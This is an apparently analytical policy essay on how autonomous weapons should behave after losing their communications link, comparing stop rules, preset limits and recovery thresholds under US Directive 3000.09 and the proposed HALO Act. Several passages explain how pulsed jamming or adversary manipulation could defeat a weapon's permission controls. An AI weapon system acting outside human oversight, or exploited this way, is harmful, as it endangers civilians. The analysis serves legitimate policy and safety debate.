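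Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, made a more sweeping claim in 2023. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He accepted that people could watch what the AI was doing, but thought they would lose if they tried to intervene. In July 2026, after leaving office, he said that AI should decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person, but that "you got to be confident of that", according to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026).

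Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College doubt that human approval would mean much in a fast war anyway. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, they predict that people who face more decisions than they can handle will start approving them in bundles, deferring to the machine or changing its settings without permission. Hill and Gerras cite a user of Lavender, an AI system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza, who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt like a rubber stamp.

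If they are right, a working link is worth less than it seems. In the model, an operator who approves everything adds nothing, so the supervised attack is worth 4 instead of 8. Jamming then gains the defender 4 if the munition has a stop rule and nothing if it keeps attacking. This weakens the safety case for stopping, because the rule would halt weapons because they had lost a check that nobody was really making. One could equally conclude that the operator needs fewer decisions and more time.

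Some claims about speed concern jamming rather than killing. Bob Work, a former senior Pentagon official, told Atherton that humans could not keep up with software that constantly scans for signals and jams them, and that machines would have to fight machines. That is a reason to automate the defence of the communications link, which would make lost contact rarer.

### Signals that give a position away

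Even a working link can be dangerous to use. Mind Matters, a website about artificial intelligence, points out that an enemy can detect the signals that control a weapon. A stop rule could add to the danger by making operators keep transmitting. If a munition stops unless it receives a signal from its operator every 30 seconds, a crew that ceases transmitting to avoid artillery fire will also lose the use of its weapon.

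A crew can partly avoid being located through its radio link by placing its antenna some distance away. The munition can also listen without transmitting, although the operator then receives no video. A fibre-optic cable carries both video and commands and emits no radio signal. The need for concealment is therefore mostly a reason to use links that are harder to detect. It is also a reason for a crew to choose a target, launch and then stay silent while the weapon finishes the attack. It becomes a reason to let the weapon choose new targets only if the weapon has to search beyond the reach of a cable and any relay would reveal the crew's position.

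### Weapons that are normally out of reach

An enemy hardly needs to jam a submerged submarine, which is usually out of radio contact anyway. A submarine's crew can decide what to do while out of contact, but an uncrewed vehicle has no one aboard to decide. Michael lists underwater vehicles among the machines the military wants to make more autonomous. A stop rule that treated ordinary silence as a lost link would disarm such a vehicle soon after it dived. A usable rule would have to allow for the silence, for example by letting the vehicle attack for 48 hours after each scheduled contact. However, the vehicle might have to raise an antenna to make contact and risk revealing itself.

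Thurnher thought autonomous weapons were well suited to use underwater, because attacks there are less likely to harm civilians. But he also thought that underwater systems without regular communications would be the hardest to update when the rules of engagement changed. He wanted commanders to be able to recall any weapon they could not update, and to shut down any autonomous weapon immediately, but it is hard to see how they could do either while a vehicle is out of contact.

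This is the strongest operational argument for letting a weapon choose new targets while out of contact. Engineers can improve underwater links only so far, and a warship remains a military target for as long as the vehicle waits. But the vehicle could also act on outdated orders for longer than any drone could.

### Opponents who accept no limit

Many of these writers also fear that a stop rule would bind only the countries that obey it. Swope writes that neither Russia nor China seems cautious about autonomous weapons and that delay would give them a huge advantage. In 2012, Thurnher urged the United States to commit fully to autonomous targeting so that rivals would not surpass it. Other countries are reluctant to accept limits too. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes Ukrainian drones used near Bakhmut as probably the first to kill people autonomously.

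In the model, if both sides jam and only one has a stop rule, that side gets nothing from each jammed attack while its opponent gets 4. But the rule is a disadvantage only where carrying on is worth something. If the penalty for a wrong hit is 200, the side without the rule gets −3 and would do better to stop. Because an opponent's willingness to make mistakes doesn't make one's own less damaging, the arms-race argument adds urgency to the case for choosing new targets where that case is already good, as with warships at sea, and adds little elsewhere. Horowitz similarly expects autonomous weapons to work best on "cleaner" battlefields. He finds it easier to imagine an autonomous aircraft that hunts enemy bombers than an autonomous tank, which would probably need a lot of human oversight.

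Swope also hopes that if the United States develops autonomous weapons now, those developed elsewhere will be more likely to reflect respect for the law of war. He doesn't explain why Russia or China would copy the restraint along with the technology.

Armed forces that fear their opponents have a reason to refuse a rule that binds only their own side. A treaty that bound everyone would in principle remove that reason, but software determines what a weapon does when it loses its link, and Petraeus and Flanagan report that Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks. An inspector could watch a drone stop when its link failed and still not know what it would do after the next update. Armed forces that doubt their opponents would comply may therefore reject even a rule they would like everyone to follow.

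## The case for limits set before launch

Some people would let a weapon that has lost contact keep working, and sometimes attacking, within limits that a commander set before launch. In the most detailed proposals, those limits tighten as the weapon's information gets worse. Supporters often begin their argument with mission command, because armies have long had to decide what people may do when no orders can reach them.

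### Soldiers out of contact

The US Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on mission command, assumes that no plan can account for every possibility. Commanders therefore give subordinates a short statement of intent, which sets out the purpose of the operation and the conditions that should exist when it ends. Subordinates follow their orders until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation. If they have time, they then call the commander and recommend a new course. If they can't make contact, the Army requires them to depart from the orders, act within the intent and report when they can.

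One of the manual's examples is the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups of them cut communications lines, set up roadblocks and attacked anything nearby that looked German or Italian. The most exaggerated German reports put the number of paratroopers at ten times the real figure. A rule that made units halt when they lost contact would have prevented most of this.

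Under mission command, subordinates who lose contact can act without asking first, but the commander's intent still binds them and is no wider than before. The manual also lists risk, legal and ethical ambiguity, training and trust among the factors that should determine how much freedom a commander allows. Mission command therefore supports preset limits at least as well as it supports a weapon that carries on after losing contact.

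Air-defence crews work under one of three settings that limit when they may fire. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order, under "weapons tight" only at targets they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. *Machines Under Command*, an essay in the conservative Claremont Institute's magazine The American Mind, proposes the same settings for autonomous weapons. It would allow "tight" or "free" against warships in the Taiwan Strait but require "hold" in central Tehran, where a person would have to authorise each attack. A weapon on "hold" that loses its link cannot get that authorisation, so the setting would work much like a rule that makes it stop. The essay does not explain how a commander would change the setting of a weapon that nobody can reach.

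### Intent for a machine

*Commander's Intent for Machines* (Corbett, 2025), written for the Modern War Institute, extended the idea to drones. Corbett, a lieutenant colonel who leads a research team at the Army Cyber Institute, gives a fictional example in which a ground unit launches drones to search for a ranked list of enemy equipment in areas where planners expect to find it. Jamming soon cuts the drones off, and each falls back on "key tasks" stored before launch. It visits the areas in order, compares its camera images with the list and works out the coordinates of any match, without GPS if necessary. Then it flies back towards the place where it lost the link, and on towards its operator, until it can report the target and receive new tasks. The drone never uses a weapon, though Corbett acknowledges that other units would probably attack the targets it reported.

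Corbett proposes a good use for a drone that may not attack, but the proposal resembles mission command less than the title suggests. In the Army's manual, key tasks are things the whole force must achieve, such as controlling a piece of terrain, and subordinates use them to work out what to do when the plan fails. Corbett's drone has a list of places to visit and objects to look for, which is a back-up plan that can fail for the same reasons as the first one. If the enemy has moved its launchers into a wood outside the listed areas, a scout might notice fresh tracks and follow them, while the drone would photograph empty fields.

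The difference matters most when something happens that the people giving the orders did not foresee. A soldier sent to destroy a radar may find villagers celebrating a ceasefire and understand that the mission has changed, while a munition would detect only a matching radar signal. Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, expects complex autonomous weapons to be able to decline an instruction that conflicts with a higher goal. This would make them more like the soldier, but their designers would have to foresee the conflict or trust the weapon to recognise one they had not foreseen.

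Soldiers also miss things, as Ramos's platoon did in Khowst even with its radios working, and frightened or angry people break limits that software would keep. But the Army gives a soldier out of contact more freedom when the plan fails because a person on the spot probably understands more than headquarters does. A munition that has lost its link, its position and its view has less information than anyone, which is a reason to give it less freedom.

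### Lose permission at once, regain it slowly

Oktenli's August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute turns this into a rule for software. He is mainly concerned with what happens after a weapon has correctly lost permission to attack. Suppose its link has dropped, satellite navigation has become unreliable and smoke covers the target, so the software has restricted what the weapon may do. Then one condition improves, as when the link briefly returns or the software tracks a target steadily for a few seconds. If the software restores permission by reversing the steps that removed it, full permission may return as soon as one reading crosses a threshold. An enemy who can briefly improve that reading, or briefly stop interfering with it, gains some control over when the weapon may fire.

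Oktenli's principle is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." When a required condition fails, the weapon immediately loses the permission that depends on it. It regains that permission only with sustained good evidence, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or some combination. Without these requirements, he expects "permission flapping", in which the weapon keeps switching between higher and lower permission states because its evidence hovers around a threshold.

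He does not want one set of numbers for every weapon, since a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a different recovery rule from a munition near civilians. Instead he proposes a process in four parts:

1. Developers write down what must be true for each kind of action, from navigating and transmitting to tracking a target and attacking it. Lawyers and commanders review these conditions before anyone uses the weapon.
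2. Developers set separate conditions for losing a permission and for regaining it.
3. They tie a regained permission to the evidence that earned it. If the sensor picture, position estimate, target track or software version changes before the attack, the permission does not carry over.
4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself, for example with jamming that comes in pulses.

A weapon that is not allowed to attack can still navigate, keep a target under observation, change position, relay data or return to a set area. Oktenli would also continue to allow attacks on some types of target if several independent onboard sensors support the attack, but would require outside confirmation for others.

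In a June 2026 article for the same institute, he put more weight on human approval. A mechanism outside the AI, ideally based in separate hardware, would decide whether the weapon may act, so that an enemy who deceived the AI could not also make the AI approve the attack. A person would have to authorise any strike near protected civilian infrastructure, and the weapon would abort if no authorisation arrived within a fixed time. In effect, his proposal would stop such strikes whenever the link is down.

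In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, proposes tying a drone's permissions to place and time. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, each with a risk rating, a maximum level of autonomy and an expiry time. A drone that flew from empty fields into a village would switch to stricter settings when it crossed a line on its stored map, without needing a message. When a cell's designation expired, the drone would drop to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new one. Armies already open and close areas for attack in a similar way, using "kill boxes". Carey also sees this as a way to hold people responsible, because investigators could identify who set each boundary and ask whether that person had classified the cell correctly.

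### The radar hunter, minute by minute

The radar-hunting munition can combine the two approaches. Suppose its commander has marked every known building in the 10 km square on its map and set these rules (the figures are invented). While the link works, the munition may attack any listed radar as the operator watches. Without a link, it may attack a listed radar only if its radio seeker and camera both identify the target and the target is at least 1 km from any marked building. It may not start an attack if its position estimate could be off by more than 200 m or if the camera has no clear view. All permission to attack ends at minute 38.

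| Minute | Event | What the munition may do | What must be true before a lost permission returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Link, navigation and view all work | Attack any listed radar in the square; the operator can call it off | No permission lost yet |
| 12 | Link fails | Attack only isolated radars that seeker and camera both identify | For other listed radars: a steady link for 60 seconds and the operator's renewed approval |
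| 18 | Satellite navigation fails; possible position error passes 200 m | Start no attacks; search, track, record positions and fly towards the place where the link failed | For isolated radars: the camera matches three landmarks to the map, and possible error stays below 100 m for 60 seconds |
| 24 | Smoke hides the ground | Identify no new targets; follow radar signals and look for a clearer view | For identifying targets: a clear picture for 20 seconds |
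| 27 | Link returns for 3 seconds | Send its position and tracks; no permission returns | Same conditions as before |
| 30 | Smoke clears | After 20 seconds, identify and track radars, but start no attacks | For isolated radars: the position check from minute 18 |
| 33 | Camera matches a third landmark; possible error falls below 100 m | From minute 34, attack isolated radars after identifying them afresh | For other listed radars: the link and approval conditions from minute 12 |
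| 38 | Attack period ends | Disarm and crash in an empty place | No permission can return |

The munition loses its link at minute 12, and the attack period ends at minute 38. It may attack isolated radars for ten of those 26 minutes, from minute 12 to 18 and from minute 34 to 38. A strict stop rule would prevent it from attacking at all after losing the link, while a rule that let it carry on regardless would allow attacks for all 26 minutes. People who want a stop rule would object most to letting it attack again at minute 34, 22 minutes after an operator last supervised it. A commander with aircraft on the way might object more to the 16 minutes before that, when the munition could find a radar but not attack it.

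### A higher bar for getting permission back

The munition keeps its permission while its possible position error is no more than 200 m, but once it loses permission, it regains it only when the error falls below 100 m. Engineers call this gap between the two limits hysteresis. A household thermostat works similarly when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that the boiler does not start and stop every few seconds.

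The same method can govern target identification. Suppose that every five seconds the software scores its confidence that an object is a listed radar, and the scores are 0.74, 0.68, 0.72, 0.69, 0.73, 0.91 and 0.71. With a single threshold of 0.70, the munition loses and regains permission to attack twice within 20 seconds, and it still has permission at the last score. Now suppose it loses permission below 0.70 but regains it only after its scores have stayed at 0.90 or above for 20 seconds. It loses permission at the second score and does not regain it, because only one later score reaches 0.90.

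Oktenli is applying an established idea. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) surveys software that takes over when a main controller nears a safety limit. It distinguishes "unlatched" systems, which hand back control as soon as the violation ends, from "latched" systems, which wait for a separate condition, such as a fixed time or a human decision. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) replaces the condition "risk OK" with "risk OK for T seconds" and proves that the controller keeps its mathematical guarantee. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the main controller regains control only when a measure of how far the system has strayed falls to a set fraction of the limit.

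These controllers have a back-up designed to bring the machine to safety, but a weapon may have no state that is safe for everyone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar problem with robots, since a robot that is supporting a person cannot safely just stop. The paper's rule for resuming is stricter than Oktenli's, because the robot needs renewed authority as well as an end to the fault. If a person had to renew that authority, the munition in the table could not attack again after minute 18 unless the link returned.

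### What the limits are worth

In the earlier model of a jammed attack, carrying on was worth +4 with the lower cost for a wrong hit and −3 with the higher cost, as over a town. Suppose half of all jammed munitions are over open country, where the lower cost applies, and half are over towns:

- If all carry on, the average is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0.5.
- If all stop, it is 0.
- If they carry on only over open country, it is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

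This is the main attraction of preset limits, but the average of 2 depends on the munitions being able to tell towns from open country. If their maps are so old that the munitions treat every town as open country, the average falls back to 0.5. If their position estimates are so poor that they treat everywhere as a town, it falls to 0. Useful limits therefore need recent maps and good navigation, and jamming makes both harder to get.

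### Maps that go out of date

Supporters of a stop rule can point out that preset limits also become outdated. If medics pitched a clinic tent 300 m from a radar at minute 20, the munition could pass all its checks at minute 34 and attack, because the tent would not be on its map. The Army recognises the same problem with people. Its mission-command manual describes shared understanding as "perishable" and says that commanders and subordinates have to communicate to maintain it.

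Carey accepts that keeping the map right as the battle moves is "the real work". He argues that choosing a drone's settings before launch is not enough, partly because changing them in flight requires a connection. But updating his map in flight also requires a connection.

An expiry time would limit the damage. If the commander trusted the map for only 15 minutes after losing contact, the munition would lose permission to attack at minute 27 and would not regain it at minute 34. The preset limits would then include a delayed stop rule. With a delay of zero, the munition would stop choosing targets at minute 12. With a delay of 26 minutes, the rule would not take effect before the attack period ended. Part of the dispute is therefore about how long a commander's assumptions remain good enough to act on.

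### Jamming in pulses

People who want weapons to carry on after losing contact make the opposite complaint, that cautious limits still give the enemy a sanctuary. Oktenli replies that leaving full permission in place does not defeat jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". This is a good answer where hitting the wrong target would do serious harm. But a munition that can only watch a radar is little help to a commander who needs it destroyed, unless the munition can report the radar's position to someone who can attack it. An enemy who learnt of the 1 km rule could also park its radars beside buildings and jam the link. The law of war forbids using civilians as shields, but not every army obeys it.

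Slow recovery creates another weakness. Suppose the munition relied on satellite navigation and needed 60 unbroken seconds of good signal to regain permission to attack. An enemy who jammed the signal for 2 seconds in every 50 could keep it from ever attacking, with a transmitter on only 4% of the time. If permission returned instantly, the same pulses would block attacks only about 4% of the time. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. He uses this to argue against instant recovery, because the enemy could shape when the weapon may act, but it also counts against a long waiting period.

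A more tolerant condition would help. If it required 54 good seconds out of the last 60, those pulses would not block the munition, and the enemy would have to jam for more than 6 seconds a minute, over two and a half times as much. But it would also allow more doubtful evidence. It is better to use evidence that a radio jammer cannot affect, which is why the munition in the table checks its position against landmarks. The enemy would then need smoke or decoys as well as a transmitter.

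### How to test permissions

The Pentagon's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational and live-fire tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. These include tests of "cognitive electronic attack" (jamming that adapts to its target) and attempts to deceive or corrupt the AI. Testers must also combine real systems with simulations to explore failures and degraded states safely. Once a system is in service, they must support ways to disengage it or return it to a safer mode if it performs badly. Oktenli thinks the Pentagon's manual and directive already require most of what his proposal needs, but he would add a record of the permission state over time as a standard test result. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, so weapons that use them would need other procedures.

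To test the radar-hunting munition, engineers could fly it with a dummy warhead and jam it on a schedule. Every second, they would log the true state of its link, position and view, along with the software's estimate of each and the permissions the munition had. They could then measure how long it kept a permission after the evidence failed, and how often it regained one too early. The engineers should time some jamming pulses just under and just over 60 seconds apart to expose any mistake in the recovery timer.

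Such tests need many runs. If the munition never regains permission too early in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that the true rate of this failure is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, most of them presumably in simulation. Ten yes-or-no conditions can also combine in 1,024 ways, not counting the order in which they fail. The manual suggests combinatorial testing, which covers such interactions systematically, but neither this nor repeated trials helps much if the enemy invents a kind of jamming that the testers did not simulate.

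Fasano and Silva (2026), in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, found that the Pentagon has no structured methods for developing and testing rules about what an autonomous system must never do. Fasano, a naval officer, and Silva, a submarine engineer, propose a separate software component that enforces these prohibitions however the rest of the software changes. Developers would check each update against the prohibitions. A small component with fixed rules is much easier to test than an image-recognition network. But if the network classifies a church steeple as a radar with a confidence of 0.95, the component may allow the attack. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) also cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

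*Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's research proposal to DARPA, reports 350 simulated runs under attack. His design, which uses hysteresis and a waiting period, had an unsafe-action rate of 3.4%, compared with 42.3% for a single on-off threshold. He proposed 75 further runs on a small rover with $484 worth of parts. In those runs, an "unsafe action" would be a command that exceeded the speed or turning limit for the rover's current permission level. The runs would test whether the software keeps to its limits, but not whether a weapon with such limits would attack the right targets. Oktenli has filed provisional patents on the design, so he has an interest in its success.

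An armed force that ran such tests would have good reason to keep the details secret, because an enemy who learnt the 60-second figure would know how often to jam. Other governments would then have to take the armed force's word that the limits existed and that the weapon kept to them.

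## What US rules have required since 2012

From 2012 until January 2023, a written Pentagon rule prohibited some of its weapons from taking certain actions when they lost contact. A Senate bill would restore a wider version of the rule. Pentagon officials wrote both the rule and its replacement, so the two texts are some evidence of what one large military will accept.

### A sentence in the first directive

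The Department of Defense issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. It allowed semi-autonomous weapons to go through ordinary procurement. It also allowed this for supervised autonomous weapons that defended crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets, and for autonomous systems that used non-lethal means, such as electronic attack, against equipment. Every other autonomous weapon needed the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

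The rule on lost contact applied to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Designers had to make sure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" such a weapon would not choose and attack a target or specific target group that no authorised operator had selected. It could still finish an attack on a target its operator had marked. This was the narrower kind of stop rule, which bars only attacks on new targets. The Pentagon did not require the weapon to return, disarm or crash.

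The rule restricted the armed forces very little. A semi-autonomous weapon is not meant to choose its own targets even when its link works, so the rule took away no permission the weapon had before the link failed. The Pentagon ruled out only a back-up mode in which jamming would turn the weapon into an autonomous one. Ruling it out was worthwhile, because engineers whose drones keep losing their links will think of such a mode fairly quickly.

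The rule did not cover weapons that officials had approved as autonomous. Suppose the radar-hunting munition from the earlier example came in two versions. In the first, the operator has to pick each radar. If this version lost its link at minute 12, it could still dive on a radar the operator had picked at minute 11, but it could not pick another. In the second, the munition picks the radars and the operator can call off its attacks. This version would have needed senior approval, because hunting radars is not local defence. Once approved, it could have lost its link and gone on picking radars until minute 40, so the rule restricted only the version that was already under closer control.

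The directive may have allowed exceptions to the rule even for semi-autonomous weapons. The three officials could consider any "autonomous or semi-autonomous" weapon that fell outside the ordinary categories. That would have included a drone with a back-up mode triggered by jamming, and nothing in the directive stopped the officials from approving it. On this reading, the sentence mainly determined which weapons could skip senior review.

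It is also unclear whether the sentence covered loitering munitions, which are drones that act as the missile. The directive listed platforms and munitions separately, and a loitering munition is arguably both. A designer could have called it a munition and claimed that the rule was meant only for missiles aboard a drone.

### The sentence disappears

Officials amended the directive in May 2017, but only to update job titles and references, according to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The sentence on lost contact therefore remained until 25 January 2023, when the department replaced the whole directive with a version that omits that sentence.

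The Pentagon gave only general reasons for the update, and none of the accounts below explains why the sentence was removed. *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* (Department of Defense) cited changes in the department and the world over the previous decade, and a requirement to reissue directives within certain periods. In War on the Rocks, someone who worked on the update also mentioned the ten-year deadline for reissuing. The official news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) stressed what had stayed the same, such as the duty to use these weapons with care and in accordance with the law of war.

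Officials may have thought it redundant. Under the 2023 version, a semi-autonomous weapon can skip senior review only if it has no mode meant to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone designed to pick its own targets when jammed has such a mode, so it needs senior approval, much as it probably did before. Or they may have wanted to allow weapons that can keep fighting when jammed, since the full-scale war in Ukraine was by then eleven months old.

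Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts saw the rewrite as a helpful clarification that imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, which fits either explanation. The directive also grew from 15 pages to 24, so officials had room to keep one redundant sentence. But this is only weak evidence that they deliberately loosened the rules, and there is no direct evidence that they did.

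Dropping the sentence may change less in practice than it appears to. The change matters most when a weapon malfunctions. In 2012 the Pentagon required weapons to be designed so that they would not pick new targets after losing contact. The 2023 rule depends instead on whether anyone intends the weapon to have an autonomous mode. If a software error made a drone start picking targets after losing contact, investigators could have checked whether its makers had met the 2012 design rule. Under the 2023 version, they would have to rely on the general duty to make failures acceptably rare and limit the resulting harm.

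### End the attack or ask the operator

The closest thing to a stop rule in the 2023 version is an expanded form of a duty from 2012. The 2012 version required a weapon that could not complete an engagement within the intended time to end it or seek more input from an operator. In 2023, the Pentagon extended this duty to cover the intended geographic area and other "environmental and operational constraints". The policy now includes reasoning very similar to the case for setting limits before launch.

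Losing the link does not trigger this duty, but it removes one of the two ways to comply. Suppose the munition's position estimate becomes so poor that it cannot determine whether a radar is inside its square. With a link, it could send a picture and wait for an answer, but without one it would have to leave that radar alone. This assumes that being unable to determine whether it is within its limits counts as being unable to keep to them, which the directive leaves open. A commander could also include contact with an operator among the constraints, which would make the duty work as a stop rule, but no commander has to do so.

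The Pentagon also relaxed the standard for testing and training. In 2012, testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons would behave as intended. Since 2023, they have had to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so. The newer wording is more realistic, because no finite number of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave when an enemy is trying to confuse it. It also lets officials approve a weapon that they expect to exceed its limits occasionally.

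Tests should at least reveal a hidden back-up mode. After a weapon's first operational tests, testers must look for any new operating state that a software change creates. One example would be a mode in which a weapon meant to attack marked targets chooses its own when the link fails. A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, or the countermeasures it is expected to face, differ substantially from those that applied to the approved version. A much more capable enemy jammer could therefore be a reason to review a modified weapon again.

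The glossary definition alone does not require a weapon to stop whenever its link fails. Because the directive lists jamming as a cause of failure, supporters of a stop rule might argue that stopping is the surest way to minimise failure, but the glossary's proviso about "never engaging targets" rules out this argument. Officials can still decide on other grounds that a particular weapon should stop when jammed.

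The supporters have a somewhat better argument in the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which officials added to the directive in 2023. Under the "governable" principle, the Pentagon has to be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. If nobody can contact the weapon, something on board has to do this. A timer is easy to build, unlike software that recognises its own mistakes. The principle sets no deadline for deactivation, so a drone whose battery runs out after 40 minutes might satisfy it.

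### Who can skip the review

In 2012 the exemption for defensive autonomous weapons covered those on crewed vehicles and at crewed bases. The Pentagon has since widened it to include supervised, networked weapons that defend a base from another location, and supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This change makes lost contact more likely. All weapons under the exemption may attack only equipment.

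A sailor can switch off a gun on a crewed ship by hand, but the supervisor of a gun on an uncrewed vessel relies on a data link that an enemy can jam. The gun would still count as operator-supervised and would not need senior review. This may well be acceptable, because a gun that shoots at incoming missiles over open water will seldom hit a person, and the vessel could sink if the gun stopped. But it means the Pentagon's most demanding check does not cover some weapons that can choose targets while out of contact.

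Neither version of the directive applies to mines, so a weapon that waits on the seabed for months could be exempt if the Pentagon classed it as a mine.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Under the 2012 version, the three reviewing officials could request a waiver of everything except the legal review. Since 2023 any one of four officials has been able to request one, and the waiver clause no longer mentions legal review. This change is smaller than it looks, because a separate paragraph that the waiver does not cover still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. A waiver also leaves in place the requirement that weapons end attacks that cannot stay within their limits, but it removes the senior officials' check that a weapon meets it.

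The defence act for fiscal 2026, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it will last.

### The version due in September 2026

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon must then review it every year, which CSIS points out is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The memorandum does not mention lost contact. As of early December 2026, no new version appears to be public, so the January 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can check.

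The new version has to be consistent with the policies in the memorandum, which support different responses to lost contact. The White House wants military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. A weapon that no one can reach does not meet that definition if it is read literally. But the White House also wants AI to be "robust", meaning that it maintains its performance even outside the conditions its makers intended, which favours a weapon that carries on after losing contact.

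An official who opposed a stop rule could now cite another clause, in which the president requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. An enemy who can halt a drone by jamming it has something very like that ability. But the drafters probably had suppliers and hackers in mind, and a stop rule that the Pentagon adopted knowingly differs from a supplier's hidden off switch.

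The concern about suppliers arose from a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March 2026 it took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic said today's models are not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon said a supplier should not restrict lawful military uses, particularly since, as Michael argued, nobody can foresee all of them. The June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*,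 by Nguyen and Horowitz, says this clause is largely considered a response to the dispute. The dispute was about who may set limits, so it is weak evidence of which limits the Pentagon would set for itself.

The short deadline worried Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), who wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He argued that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, the United States could lose the use of bases or airspace there. An adversary might therefore deliberately cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. Opponents of a stop rule fear that an enemy will interfere with a weapon to make it stop. Gallego's concern is interference that makes it attack the wrong target, and an enemy attempting this gains most from a weapon that carries on when its information is bad. He asked whether the Pentagon had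 assessed this threat and requested answers by 26 June.

### Schiff's wider rule

Three days after the memorandum, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would restore the 2012 sentence and extend it. Section 3(f) of the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, would apply to autonomous as well as semi-autonomous weapons, and to any that "is, or is part of, an unmanned platform". This wording removes the doubt about whether loitering munitions are covered. If communications were degraded or lost, the weapon could not choose and attack targets that no operator had selected.

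Unlike the 2012 sentence, this rule would remove a capability. The munition that picks its own radar targets would have to stop picking them at minute 12, with 28 minutes of battery left. The exact wording would therefore matter much more than it did in 2012.

One problem with the HALO Act is that the bill does not define "degraded". The definition hardly mattered under the 2012 rules, because a semi-autonomous weapon was not supposed to choose targets even over a perfect link. The HALO Act would let an autonomous weapon choose targets unless its link was degraded. If a link that carries only occasional snapshots counts as degraded, an enemy could stop the weapon from choosing targets by slowing the link without breaking it, and a submerged vehicle might never be allowed to choose a target.

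Schiff also added "general classes or specific types of targets" to the things a weapon may not attack unless an operator has selected them. He presumably meant to tighten the rule, but the wording may create a loophole. A commander who launches the munition against air-defence radars has, in a sense, selected a class of target, so the Pentagon could argue that the munition may go on attacking radars after it loses contact. That would turn the stop rule into a preset limit. The stricter reading is more natural, because the bill also lists individual targets, and nobody selected the individual radar. Schiff could remove the doubt by requiring an operator to select each target or specific group of targets.

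A weapon that never had a radio cannot lose contact, so section 3(f) alone would not restrict it. Another part of the bill might restrict it, because it requires weapons that use AI to choose or recommend targets to be designed to report their status to operators "in real time or near-real time". A weapon without any link could not do that.

The bill makes an exception for systems that defend against incoming missiles, rockets and shells, if there is no time for a person to approve each shot and no one is likely to die or suffer serious injury. The exception also lists "unmanned aircraft systems" as a separate item. As drafted, it seems to exempt drones themselves under those conditions, though Schiff probably meant systems that defend against drones.

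The different texts would treat a weapon that has lost contact as follows:

| What the weapon does without contact | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes an attack on a target its operator picked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Switches from operator-picked targets to picking its own | Barred, unless senior officials could approve an exception | Allowed if senior officials approved an autonomous mode | Barred on unmanned platforms |
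| Picks new targets within its limits, as an approved autonomous weapon | Allowed | Allowed | Barred on unmanned platforms |
| Cannot complete an attack inside its set area | No express rule | Must end the attack | Must end the attack |
| Shoots down missiles aimed at an uncrewed vessel | Allowed with senior approval | Allowed without senior approval, if designed for supervision | Allowed if there is no time to ask and no one is likely to be badly hurt |

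The HALO Act would also apply to weapons already in service. It would take effect 180 days after becoming law, and the Pentagon would then have another 180 days to review the weapons it uses. If the defence secretary could not attest that a weapon complied, the Pentagon would have to stop using it immediately. But another provision would have the secretary report any justification for keeping non-compliant weapons in the field. The two provisions are hard to reconcile, and an armed force that wanted to resist the rule would start with that conflict.

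### An override until the machine is good enough

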